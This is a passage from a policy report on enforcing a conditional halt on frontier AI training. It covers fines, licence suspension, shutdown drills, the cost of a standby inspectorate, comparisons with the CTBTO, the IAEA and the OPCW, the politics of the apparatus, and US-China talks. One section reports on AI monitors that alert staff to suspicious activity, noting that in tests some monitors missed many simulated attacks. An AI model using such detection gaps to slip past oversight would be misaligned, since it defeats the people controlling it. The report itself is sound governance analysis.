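| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | after a lawsuit | no, covers transparency and reporting, from 2027 |
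| FRONTIER Act fine | $690 million | after a lawsuit | no, bill only |
| AI Kill Switch Act fine | $1.38 billion | after notice and a hearing | no, bill only, and not for training |
| Suspension of facility licences | about $110 million of turnover a day if every site closes | the same day | no, such licences do not exist |
| Loss of new chips | half the chips it would have had after a year, if it planned to double them | over months | partly, through export controls abroad |
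| Prison under the FRONTIER Act | up to 10 years for a person | after a trial | no, bill only |

The state fines are negligible for a firm this large, since $1 million is about 13 minutes of its turnover. They may still help get the required reports filed, because a company gains little by missing a filing deadline.

Licence suspension is the strongest financial sanction in the table, and the only one that also stops the run. Closing every site for thirty days would cost the firm about $3.3 billion in turnover, nearly three times the EU maximum. Officials could suspend the licence without first winning a case. But closing every site would also cut off customers, so a threat to suspend only the permission to train is probably more credible.

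Cutting off new chips would come too late to affect the current run. Fines and penalties against staff do little against a state project, because a state won't fine itself and can protect its staff.

Personal criminal liability works differently because the people who make the decisions receive only part of the company's gain, and the company cannot serve their sentences. The FRONTIER Act would punish anyone who wilfully breaches an order, or directs others to, with up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Such a law would give an engineer a good reason to refuse an unlawful instruction. It could also frighten staff into hiding an incident they had helped to cause, so it would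 need to protect those who report early.

None of the fines alone can stop the run in time, because an investigation, a hearing and an appeal can take years and the example run takes 69 days. By the time the firm pays, it will have trained the model and may have copied it to other sites. Paying does not make a dangerous model safer, and most of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the breach.

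Fines are still useful alongside a stop order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against a company that had breached an order or was about to. Once the government had shown the breach, the court would have to grant the injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The government could then have an enforceable court order within days instead of waiting on a slow penalty case.

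Fines can also raise the chance of detection by funding rewards for whistleblowers. At the 10% to 30% share paid in American securities cases, a $1.2 billion fine would yield a reward of $120 million to $360 million. With that much on offer, a violation known to hundreds of engineers would be unlikely to stay secret.

Fines work best on companies that gain little from the breach. Suppose a cloud provider rents out 100,000 chips for the 69 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. It earns about $331 million and shares in none of the model's value. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would come to $690 million, so the provider should refuse if it sees at least a 48% chance of being fined. In practice the threshold is lower, because the provider could rent many of the same chips to a lawful customer. If a developer trains in its own data centres, there is no cloud provider to deter.

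### Rehearsing the stop

A state will be slow the first time it uses a legal power it has never practised using. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty whose Article IV would require each state to develop emergency plans for detecting and halting dangerous AI development, and to test them regularly. The plans would have to let the state stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the treaty's limit, initially 10^24 FLOP, or cut off access to a dangerous model. Article V would also require states to build the infrastructure for enforcement.

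That standard is demanding because the example cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in 5.6 hours, which gives officials less than a working day to notice the run, identify its owner and stop it. They could do this only if the developer had filed a notice beforehand or if meters raised an alarm automatically. Miotti's draft does not specify how often states must test or how quickly they must succeed. A conditional treaty could set both, for instance by requiring two tests a year, one of them unannounced, with every covered run stopped within six hours.

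The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a shutdown capability but would not require them to rehearse using it. Some companies have begun to prepare on their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI adopted a new procedure after the Hugging Face attack. An AI monitor alerts staff to suspicious behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

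Detection is less dependable than those figures suggest. Anthropic tested its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A drill should therefore test the shutdown separately from detection, by having officials order it when no monitor has raised an alarm. Axios also points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. A drill would show whether the operator's list of machines is complete.

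Officials need to practise the legal steps as well. They could draft the orders, serve them on a Friday evening and ask the duty judge to rule on a mock appeal. If the test stopped a real training run, the developer would lose little more than time, because it could resume from its last saved copy.

A drill with a cooperative developer will go more smoothly than a real halt would. In at least one exercise, the operator should refuse to comply, so that officials learn how long it takes to get an injunction, reach the site and cut the power themselves.

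## What it costs to keep the apparatus ready while nothing is halted

Drills, duty officers and inspectors on call cost money every year, even when nothing is halted. Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of the cost. The main treaty proposals describe the machinery without pricing it, so an estimate has to start from the number of sites, the number of staff and assumed prices.

### A low case and a high case

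Governments would pay once to build the apparatus and then every year to keep it working. They would employ the inspectors and run the registry. Companies would pay for the equipment in their buildings if their facility licences required it, and would lose some computing time to drills.

The low case covers 335 sites, the bottom of Pilz and Heim's range for data centres above 10 MW. Governments employ 750 people, including 500 inspectors, enough to check every site within about three weeks of activation. Each employee costs $200,000 a year, including travel and offices. Each site gets $1 million of cameras, seals and power meters, which last five years. Companies assign one half-time employee per site to work with the inspectors. Once a year, a tenth of all chips stand idle for a six-hour drill.

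The high case assumes 1,325 sites, the top of the range, with two resident inspectors at each and, again, one other employee for every two inspectors. Each employee costs $400,000. Each site gets $2 million of equipment. Technicians also fit taps and traffic limiters, at $10,000 a rack, to the 202,000 racks that would hold the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted. All this equipment lasts three years. Companies assign two full-time employees to each site, and every chip stops for two six-hour drills a year. An idle chip costs $2 an hour in both cases.

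| Cost in millions of dollars | Paid by | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| To build: registry and secure files | public | 50 | 300 |
| To build: one year's pay while staff train | public | 150 | 1,590 |
| To build: equipment at sites | companies | 335 | 4,670 |
| Total to build | | 535 | 6,560 |
| Each year: government staff | public | 150 | 1,590 |
| Each year: registry upkeep | public | 10 | 60 |
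| Each year: replacing equipment | companies | 67 | 1,557 |
| Each year: companies' own staff | companies | 34 | 1,060 |
| Each year: chips idle during drills | companies | 24 | 485 |
| Total each year | | 285 | 4,752 |

In both cases, two years of upkeep cost more than construction. A government that budgets only for building the apparatus would therefore run short almost at once. The high case costs about 17 times as much each year as the low case, largely because it has four times as many sites, resident inspectors instead of visiting ones, and equipment on every rack.

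Even the high case is small next to what companies spend on AI data centres. If the world's stock of chips doubles in a year, owners buy about 20 million chips. At an assumed $25,000 each, including a share of the server and building, they would spend roughly $500 billion. Upkeep would add between 0.06% and 1% to that. If owners bought half as many chips at $20,000 each, they would spend about $200 billion, and the high case would add 2.4%.

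The most expensive equipment is there to keep inference running during a halt. At $2 per chip per hour, switching off all 20.2 million chips would cost about $970 million a day. Equipment that let half of them keep working would save $485 million a day, so the $4.7 billion in the high case would pay for itself after ten days of a halt. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that reliable checks on chips lower the cost of monitoring and make an agreement easier to adopt.

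Companies would pay for the equipment every year, whether or not a halt came. Buying and replacing it over ten years without a halt would cost about $20 billion. Keeping half the chips running during a 90-day halt would save about $44 billion. On money alone, equipping every site makes sense only if the chance of such a halt within the decade is above roughly 46%. Governments could lower that threshold by equipping only the sites they intend to keep open.

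### The nuclear test-ban network

The closest example of a standby apparatus is the one for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid every nuclear explosion. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The treaty is dormant because it lacks ratifications, whereas a training halt would be dormant until its trigger was declared met.

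The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires its verification system to be working on the day the treaty enters into force, so its signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to build and run the system beforehand. The commission, usually called the CTBTO, operates stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, and others that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

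The commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 total $3.15 billion, or about $108 million a year, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). About 80% of this went to verification. Only $558 million, or 18% of the total, was for installing and upgrading stations. Hardware is also likely to be a minor part of the cost of a halt apparatus that stays dormant for long.

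CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a budget of $139.3 million for each of 2025 and 2026. Part of the budget is in euros, which CTBTO counts at one dollar each. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the total would have been about $149 million. Actual spending in 2025 was $158 million, partly from funds for capital and multi-year projects.

At the end of 2025, 293 of the network's 321 planned stations were certified, and work on 13 had not started. Only 42 of the 89 host countries had an agreement in force that lets the commission import equipment free of tax and customs duty. An AI treaty would need such agreements with far fewer countries. In 2024, data from the certified stations was available 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of station.

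The commission also has trouble collecting its dues. In 2007 the United States, its largest contributor, owed $38 million and lost its vote (The Washington Times, 2007). The organisation warned then that it could not finish the network without the money. States had paid about 94% of their dues for 2024 by the end of that year, but only 84% of those for 2025, which left about $22 million unpaid. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 94 states that had paid their 2026 dues in full by 26 July and 27 that had paid in part, including China and Russia. The United States is on neither list. In August 2026 The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) described the funding problems as a threat to global monitoring.

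The stations work every day, but no state can request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. Until then, the 33 staff of the inspection division write procedures, test equipment and train. The commission held full-scale exercises in 2008 and 2014 and planned the third for October and November 2026 in Namibia, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. An inspector could have served for a decade between the second and third exercises without taking part in one.

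A halt apparatus would probably cost more per site than the test-ban network and become obsolete sooner. A test-ban station stays useful for decades if its parts are replaced, because the treaty lists the stations in advance and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground exactly as it did in 1996. AI clusters appear, grow and move, and a tap built for one generation of racks may not fit the next. Unlike the test-ban stations, which stand outside the places they monitor, the meters for a halt would have to go inside private data centres, where the owner has reasons to object and opportunities to tamper.

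### A register for a draft that nobody has called

The U.S. Selective Service System keeps a list of young men for a possible military draft. The last draft ended in 1973, and officials cannot call anyone up unless Congress passes a new law, but nearly all men aged 18 to 25 have had to register since 1980. The agency has recently cost about $30 million a year, less than a fifth of the public upkeep in the low case.

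In 2012, when the Selective Service System's budget was about $24 million, the GAO compared keeping it at full readiness with cheaper alternatives. Under full readiness, the military's plans called for the first recruits about six months after mobilisation. Selective Service estimated that delivering them from a reduced standby, with a much smaller staff, would take more than two years. The standby would have saved only a few million dollars a year.

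A two-year rebuild would be much more damaging to a halt. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold within two years. If officials began rebuilding a neglected apparatus only when the trigger was met, they might have ten times as many chips to account for by the time they finished, and developers could keep training in the meantime.

The draft register also shows that a list can exist and still be of little use. Bernard Rostker, who ran the agency when registration resumed in 1980, told a national commission in 2019 that the list was too inaccurate for a fair draft, because young men rarely report a change of address. The chip registry has the same weakness to a greater degree, because half of all chips may be less than a year old, while a man stays on the draft register for about eight years. But chips belong to companies, which are far fewer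 than young men, and officials could fine them or suspend their licences for failing to report.

### The budgets of the IAEA and the OPCW

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates enforce treaties already in effect. According to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), the United States and China account for 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, "roughly $250 million". That figure could be the whole budget or the two countries' share, but the second reading fits better because the agency's regular budget has been above €400 million in recent years. A $250 million share would imply a total of about $555 million, which also covers nuclear safety and help for developing countries.

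The OPCW's yearly budget is €83 million (about $91 million). In November 2026 a quarter of it was unpaid, mainly because the United States had not paid all its dues for the year, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*, a Japanese news report.

These bodies and the CTBTO together cost about $785 million a year. The public share of upkeep would be $160 million in the low case, slightly more than the CTBTO's budget, and $1.65 billion in the high case, about twice the three budgets combined.

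The OPCW's budget suggests that the low case underestimates costs. The organisation has about 100 inspectors and spends roughly $910,000 per inspector, because each one depends on laboratories, planners and managers. The low case assumes $300,000. At the OPCW's rate, the low case's 500 inspectors would cost $455 million a year, raising its total yearly cost from $285 million to $590 million. The high case would rise from $4.8 billion to about $5.6 billion.

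The nuclear and chemical inspectorates are a poor guide to how long an AI inspectorate's skills and equipment would last. AI chips change, so training and instruments for inspecting them go out of date, while those for enriched uranium and nerve agents stay useful because the materials' properties don't change. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also stay in practice by working at real sites every week, whereas a dormant inspectorate would have to pay for drills.

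### How readiness decays

An apparatus that was ready on the day it opened can be useless five years later even if nobody decides to dismantle it.

The chip registry goes out of date first. If the stock of chips doubles yearly, a registry that isn't updated for six months would omit about 29% of them. Contact lists also go out of date as people change jobs.

Staff leave more slowly, but they are harder to replace. If 15% of inspectors leave each year and a government freezes hiring for three years, 61% remain. The specialists who can read training logs would probably leave faster, for better pay at AI companies. If 30% of them left each year, only 34% would remain after the same freeze. The apparatus would still have plenty of people to count chips, but few of them could recognise a training run.

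Frozen budgets have a similar effect without any visible cut. Since the 1980s, a group of large contributors has pressed UN bodies to keep their budgets level, at first after adjusting for inflation and later in nominal terms, according to The Korea Times. The CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027 follows the stricter nominal rule. With inflation at 3% a year, a budget frozen this way for ten years loses about a quarter of its buying power. The loss would strain an apparatus much sooner if it had to cover more chips every year.

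Equipment wears out or becomes unsuitable. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate station equipment and finished 13 of them. It has postponed many others by keeping old instruments running, and it warns that it cannot do this indefinitely.

AI chips make the problem harder because the stock grows so quickly. If technicians fitted limiters to every rack today and then stopped, half of the racks would have none after one year and three quarters after two, assuming the stock doubles annually. A newly designed device may miss most of the stock by the time it is fitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a secure processor attached to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. After three years of doubling, the chips in use when the work began would make up only an eighth of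 the stock, so engineers would need a design that also works with chips nobody has announced yet.

Whether the equipment keeps up with the number of racks depends on who pays for it. A $10,000 limiter adds 0.4% to the price of a rack of 100 chips worth $2.5 million. If the rules require manufacturers to fit one to every new rack, spending on limiters grows with the number of racks. If a government agency buys them from a fixed budget, it covers a smaller share of racks each year as the number grows.

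The compute threshold also has to fall as training grows more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then four years from now a cluster of 123 H100-equivalents could do what takes 10,000 today. Such a cluster would draw about 0.12 MW, and by Pilz and Heim's count, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW.

Stationing two resident inspectors at each of those sites would take 20,000 to 60,000 people, which no government is likely to pay for. Periodic visits at the IAEA's rate would still take 2,700 to 8,100 inspectors. With support staff and the pay assumed above, they would cost $0.8 billion to $4.9 billion a year. Many of these buildings hold no AI chips, so the number would be lower once officials had ruled them out, though ruling them out would also take work. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that enforcement becomes more expensive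 as the threshold falls, because more people become able to break the agreement.

Monitoring would also cost small sites more relative to the value of their chips. A university with 24 chips owns about $600,000 of hardware, less than the $1 million that cameras, seals and meters would cost in the low case. Either the equipment would have to become much cheaper or the owners would have to move their chips to larger sites, as MIRI's draft requires. Moving the chips would be a one-time expense that avoids the annual cost of watching thousands of small rooms.

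Waiting to build until the threshold has settled would avoid some waste, but Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should start tracking chips internationally soon because the task becomes harder with delay. Their argument is convincing for the registry and the sales records, which are cheap and describe chips that will stay in use for years. It is less convincing for equipment on racks, much of which would be obsolete before anyone used it.

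### Whether everyday uses can pay for the apparatus

For other reasons, governments and companies already want much of the information needed to enforce a halt. If they paid for it, keeping the enforcement machinery ready would need only a small budget of its own.

| Everyday use | What it would keep current | What a halt would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | chip sales records, location checks, visits to foreign buyers | chips that never cross a border |
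| Grid planning | a list of large sites and their power draw | chip counts and tenants |
| Company audits | job records and compute totals | checks that a rival government trusts |
| Incident response | night contacts, shutdown drills | a stop across all companies at once |

For years the CTBTO has shared its data with tsunami warning centres, under agreements with 22 states, and given researchers free access under 28 contracts. These uses give more countries a reason to support the network, but they bring in no fees. They have not prevented a frozen budget or unpaid dues, though the arrears might have been worse without them.

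Daily use seems to keep equipment working. The CTBTO's stations have users who notice when data stop arriving. Its inspection teams have no civilian use, and they have had two full-scale exercises in the 18 years before the one planned for Namibia. Similarly, a halt's registry and power meters would probably stay in good order because export officials and grid planners relied on them, while its seals, rack limiters and foreign inspectors' visas would probably go untested.

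Everyday uses might cover roughly a quarter to a half of the upkeep, and the rest would be funded only to be ready for a halt. In the low case, suppose other agencies and companies would pay anyway for the registry, the site equipment, the companies' own staff and the 90 inspectors needed for routine visits. That comes to about $138 million of the $285 million. In the high case, suppose they would pay for the registry, the equipment not on racks, and routine visits by 360 inspectors, with a matching share of company staff. That comes to about $1.3 billion of $4.8 billion.

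Sharing costs also gives other agencies influence over the apparatus's design. An export-control agency would station its inspectors abroad to look for chips reaching China. If the halt depends on Chinese consent, Beijing may refuse to share records with inspectors who normally work to keep chips out of China. Each agency would also drop a task once it no longer needed the information. If export controls on a type of chip ended, for example, officials might stop tracking it while it could still train a dangerous model.

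A charge on chips could pay for the rest. Spread over 20.2 million chips, public upkeep comes to about $8 per chip a year in the low case and $82 in the high case, while a chip rented out all year at $2 an hour earns $17,520. Charging for every registered chip would make the income grow with the number of chips officials had to watch. It would also give owners a small reason not to register their chips, which is an argument for collecting the charge from manufacturers at the time of sale.

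## Why a standby apparatus is politically hard to build and keep

Even at the high estimate, upkeep would add only 1% to 2.4% to what companies spend on AI data centres, so the total cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The bigger problem is who pays, and when. At that estimate, companies would pay about $3.1 billion a year. If ten of them paid most of it, each could save roughly $300 million a year by getting the scheme cancelled, so they would have good reason to lobby against it. If American taxpayers paid the whole public share, it would cost each resident about $5 a year. Few people would notice the charge or defend the scheme.

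A standby apparatus brings a benefit only if governments declare the trigger met, perhaps long after the legislators who voted for it have left office. Until then, it looks more wasteful with each year it goes unused.

A new president can also abolish the apparatus, as President Trump ended the plan to make companies report large clusters. If every change of president carried a one-in-three risk of abolition, the apparatus would have about a 30% chance of surviving three changes. A statute would protect it better than an executive order, because repeal normally needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The register for the military draft rests on a statute, and presidents of both parties have kept it since 1980.

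Treaties are similarly weak because parties can leave. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as American and Chinese switches inside each other's clusters, but governments would be even less likely to accept these for a duty that may never bind. A conditional treaty could instead keep the registry and inspections running through the notice year and bind the departing state to any halt activated in that year.

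### Whether to build before deciding to halt

Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian members of parliament that building an off switch would not in itself shut down AI development and that the political will to use one was missing, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. AI Frontiers argues that governments with inspectors in place could enforce a wide range of policies to slow AI. People who disagree about how to use the apparatus can therefore still support building it.

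MIRI researchers advise governments against building a standby apparatus and then waiting. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that states might prefer to start with steps that only keep a shutdown possible. They recommend against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. MIRI's technical governance team is working on proposals for such states anyway.

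The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to halt now and a 20% chance of agreeing to a conditional halt. If both kinds of halt work equally well once in force, the conditional one is more likely to succeed if there is more than a 25% chance that a warning governments recognise will come in time. MIRI's advice implies that such a warning is unlikely. Supporters of a conditional halt can make a timely warning more likely by choosing an early trigger.

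This comparison assumes that pursuing one agreement does not make the other less likely. Some fear that it would, because a government could answer every call for action by pointing to the treaty it had already signed. A dormant obligation might also speed up the race between developers. If a halt stops training but allows inference, the company with the best model on the day of activation keeps its lead throughout the halt. Developers who expected a halt within two years would have good reason to train as much as possible before then.

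The reply is that developers are already racing without a treaty, and that run notices and inspections would at least let officials see how fast. This is only a partial answer, since watching a race does not slow it. A treaty could reduce the reward for racing by also suspending the use of models finished in the six months before activation. It could also require governments to reconsider the trigger regularly. The MIRI draft requires a review conference every three years but says the interval may need to be shorter. It probably does, because training that becomes three times as efficient each year would be 27 times as efficient after three years.

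### Surveillance and authoritarian control

Critics of compute controls worry that a government able to monitor and switch off the world's AI chips could use that power against its opponents to entrench itself, especially since much of the economy may come to depend on those chips. Supporters often compare chips with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades. The critics reply that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can guard against bombs without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the critics know of no technical method that would detect only the dangerous ones and keep everyone else's work private.

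Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their plan, including centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology, with little public oversight. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. To guard against abuse, they propose shared international control, narrow powers and transparency.

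Comparing the loss of freedom with the danger of superintelligence persuades mainly people who think superintelligence could come soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, sees a definite loss of freedom weighed against a remote danger.

How intrusive the apparatus is depends on its threshold and monitoring methods. At a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, chip counts and power meters would cover several hundred commercial buildings and reveal nothing about individual users. The critics' description would be fairly accurate if the threshold were 16 and software scanned what people type into AI systems. More efficient training will push the threshold down over time, so an apparatus that starts out modest may become more intrusive.

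Officials may also use a dormant apparatus's powers for something else while they wait. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had already stretched export controls in this way. Legislators could reduce the risk by having one body declare the trigger met and another serve the orders, and by forbidding officials to use the registry for anything but a halt. Restricting the registry would be expensive, because export-control and grid officials could no longer share its cost.

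### The argument from competition with China

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports. Many in the industry make the same argument.

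The risk that China would catch up is a good argument against an American halt that China does not join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only around six months of an American pause. The argument is much weaker against a standby apparatus, which stops no training before activation, and against a treaty that binds both countries. The apparatus would still hurt American companies' competitive position while dormant, because Chinese inspectors could learn where American clusters are and how companies run them.

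mtslive, in *America First*, questions whether the United States needs China's agreement at all, since only American companies can currently produce a frontier model. If so, Washington could build the apparatus and use it at home first. But a lead of six months would not last through a halt of several years.

The industry is also divided. Pacing the Frontier, an open letter from employees of AI companies, helped start a debate about slowing AI so that research on controlling it could catch up. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing irresponsibly. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, though he called the risk from present models low.

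Days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit, he called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Those two steps depend on rivals and governments. A standby apparatus would help with them, because companies that agreed to slow down would want proof that the others had too. The essay makes it harder for legislators to claim that the whole industry opposes limits, but it creates no legal duty, and a company that supports pacing in general may still oppose a stop order on its own run.

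### Why each government has to see the other's apparatus

If the United States finishes its apparatus and China does not, the earlier estimates imply that American training would verifiably stop 8 days after activation and Chinese training after 128. In the 120 days between, a Chinese cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An American president who knew this would hesitate to declare the trigger met. Being ready alone is therefore a disadvantage, and each government will want evidence that the other is ready before relying on the treaty.

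Each side would want observers at the other's drills, because a list of sites would not show whether the inspectors were trained or the stop orders enforceable. According to Scher and colleagues, each would also have to trust that the other had not overlooked or hidden any clusters. They suggest that, before an agreement takes effect, states use their intelligence services to estimate the location and size of each other's clusters. A government could then quickly judge its partner's honesty by comparing the first official declaration with its own estimate.

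China may find some of this easier to build than the United States would. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's mandatory registration and testing of AI models as part of the world's most extensive AI regulation, and says the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. Because these rules cover models, China would still have to register its clusters and let foreigners check them.

### The US-China dialogue since September 2026

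On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly the same words, but called the subject AI rather than super intelligence, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both sides promised another exchange by the end of November.

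On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that none of the written statements after the talks included this agreement. As of early December, neither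 government seems to have announced a formal session of the dialogue.

The result is limited, but two parts of it could support a conditional halt. A working incident channel could be used to warn that a trigger may have been met, and shared testing methods could help the two governments agree on whether it had. Nothing announced so far covers clusters, chips in use or inspections.

The talks are also fragile. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington threaten the détente. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

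### What the polls asked

Four polls in September 2026 measured opinion on slowing AI, but none included a question about a conditional halt. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) covers a survey CBS conducted with YouGov, and Common Dreams reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. A Ukrainian article, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), summarises a poll that Public First conducted for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France and Spain.

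| Poll | Respondents | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | over 2,000 in each of six countries | pause work on more powerful AI, or continue it for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults | whether to stop or slow AI, among other questions | very few for stopping completely, general preference for slowing |
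| Data for Progress, September | over 1,300 likely US voters | the Sanders-Casar plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

The 68% support figure is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban and nobody can tell which part drew the support. Support was still broad, including 63% of Republicans.

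Support for limits looks weaker when pollsters ask about rival countries. Most respondents to the CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. In the Politico poll, Trump voters favoured a pause by only 44% to 40%, and nearly half thought the country should keep its lead even at some risk. Most Americans may want AI development slowed, but many would probably withdraw their support if they believed China was continuing.

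In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, with similar shares in both parties. That is encouraging for a scheme that has to outlast several governments, but respondents could call the goal important without giving anything up for it. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither.

### The midterms and the ballot measures

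In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of respondents to one exit poll rated AI and data centres as crucial or major in deciding their congressional vote. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures that restrict data centres. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it doesn't measure how many voters were thinking of loss of control.

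The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and write bills, but they cannot enact a halt law without Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Ratifying a treaty also takes two thirds of the senators voting.

Some Republicans are willing to work on AI safety. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three chairs. But Lori Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to her changes. She wants to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. A state could require reports from its data centres and attach conditions to their permits, but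 it could not negotiate inspections with Beijing.

Anger over electricity bills and lost jobs would probably build public support for only part of the apparatus. People worried about their bills want to know how much power a data centre uses and who pays for it. That information would help keep a list of large sites current, but concern about bills gives people no reason to pay for chip counts, foreign inspectors or shutdown drills. The energy act that Trump signed in December responds to their complaint, and if it keeps bills down, the anger may fade while the danger from AI grows.

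Local bans could make a halt harder to enforce. A ban on new data centres leaves existing clusters running and may send the next ones to places with weaker oversight. It also leaves fewer buildings to house the small clusters that inspectors want to move into monitored sites.

Fear of losing jobs is also a poor basis for supporting a training halt, because a halt that allows inference would let companies keep automating work with the models they already have. The CBS News survey found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, so fear about work does bring people to the wider cause. But a coalition that promised them a training halt would protect their jobs would lose their support, since they would soon notice that automation was continuing.

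### Building in stages

Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading from the present to their treaty. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it, but its first three stages amount to most of a standby apparatus.

In the first phase, the United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, renounce first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and declare some of what they find. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size. They also exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the locations and capacity of the data centres. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing. The ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth. The last two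 phases cover research on making superintelligence safe and then introducing it carefully.

A conditional treaty could follow the same path, with the governments signing the fourth stage as an obligation that takes effect only when triggered. If political progress stalled after the second stage, the two governments would still have a list of each other's large sites and advance notice of large runs, which would save days or weeks in an emergency.

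The paper also lists measures that governments could begin now. Intelligence agencies could find out where the world's chips are, and officials could fund trials of satellite verification. Researchers could study which test results should trigger action, and governments could decide how to respond to each milestone before any model reaches it.

Many of these steps also have supporters who want them for other reasons.

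| Step | What it would allow in a halt | Who wants it for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | quick warning that a trigger may have been met | the Trump administration and the Chinese government |
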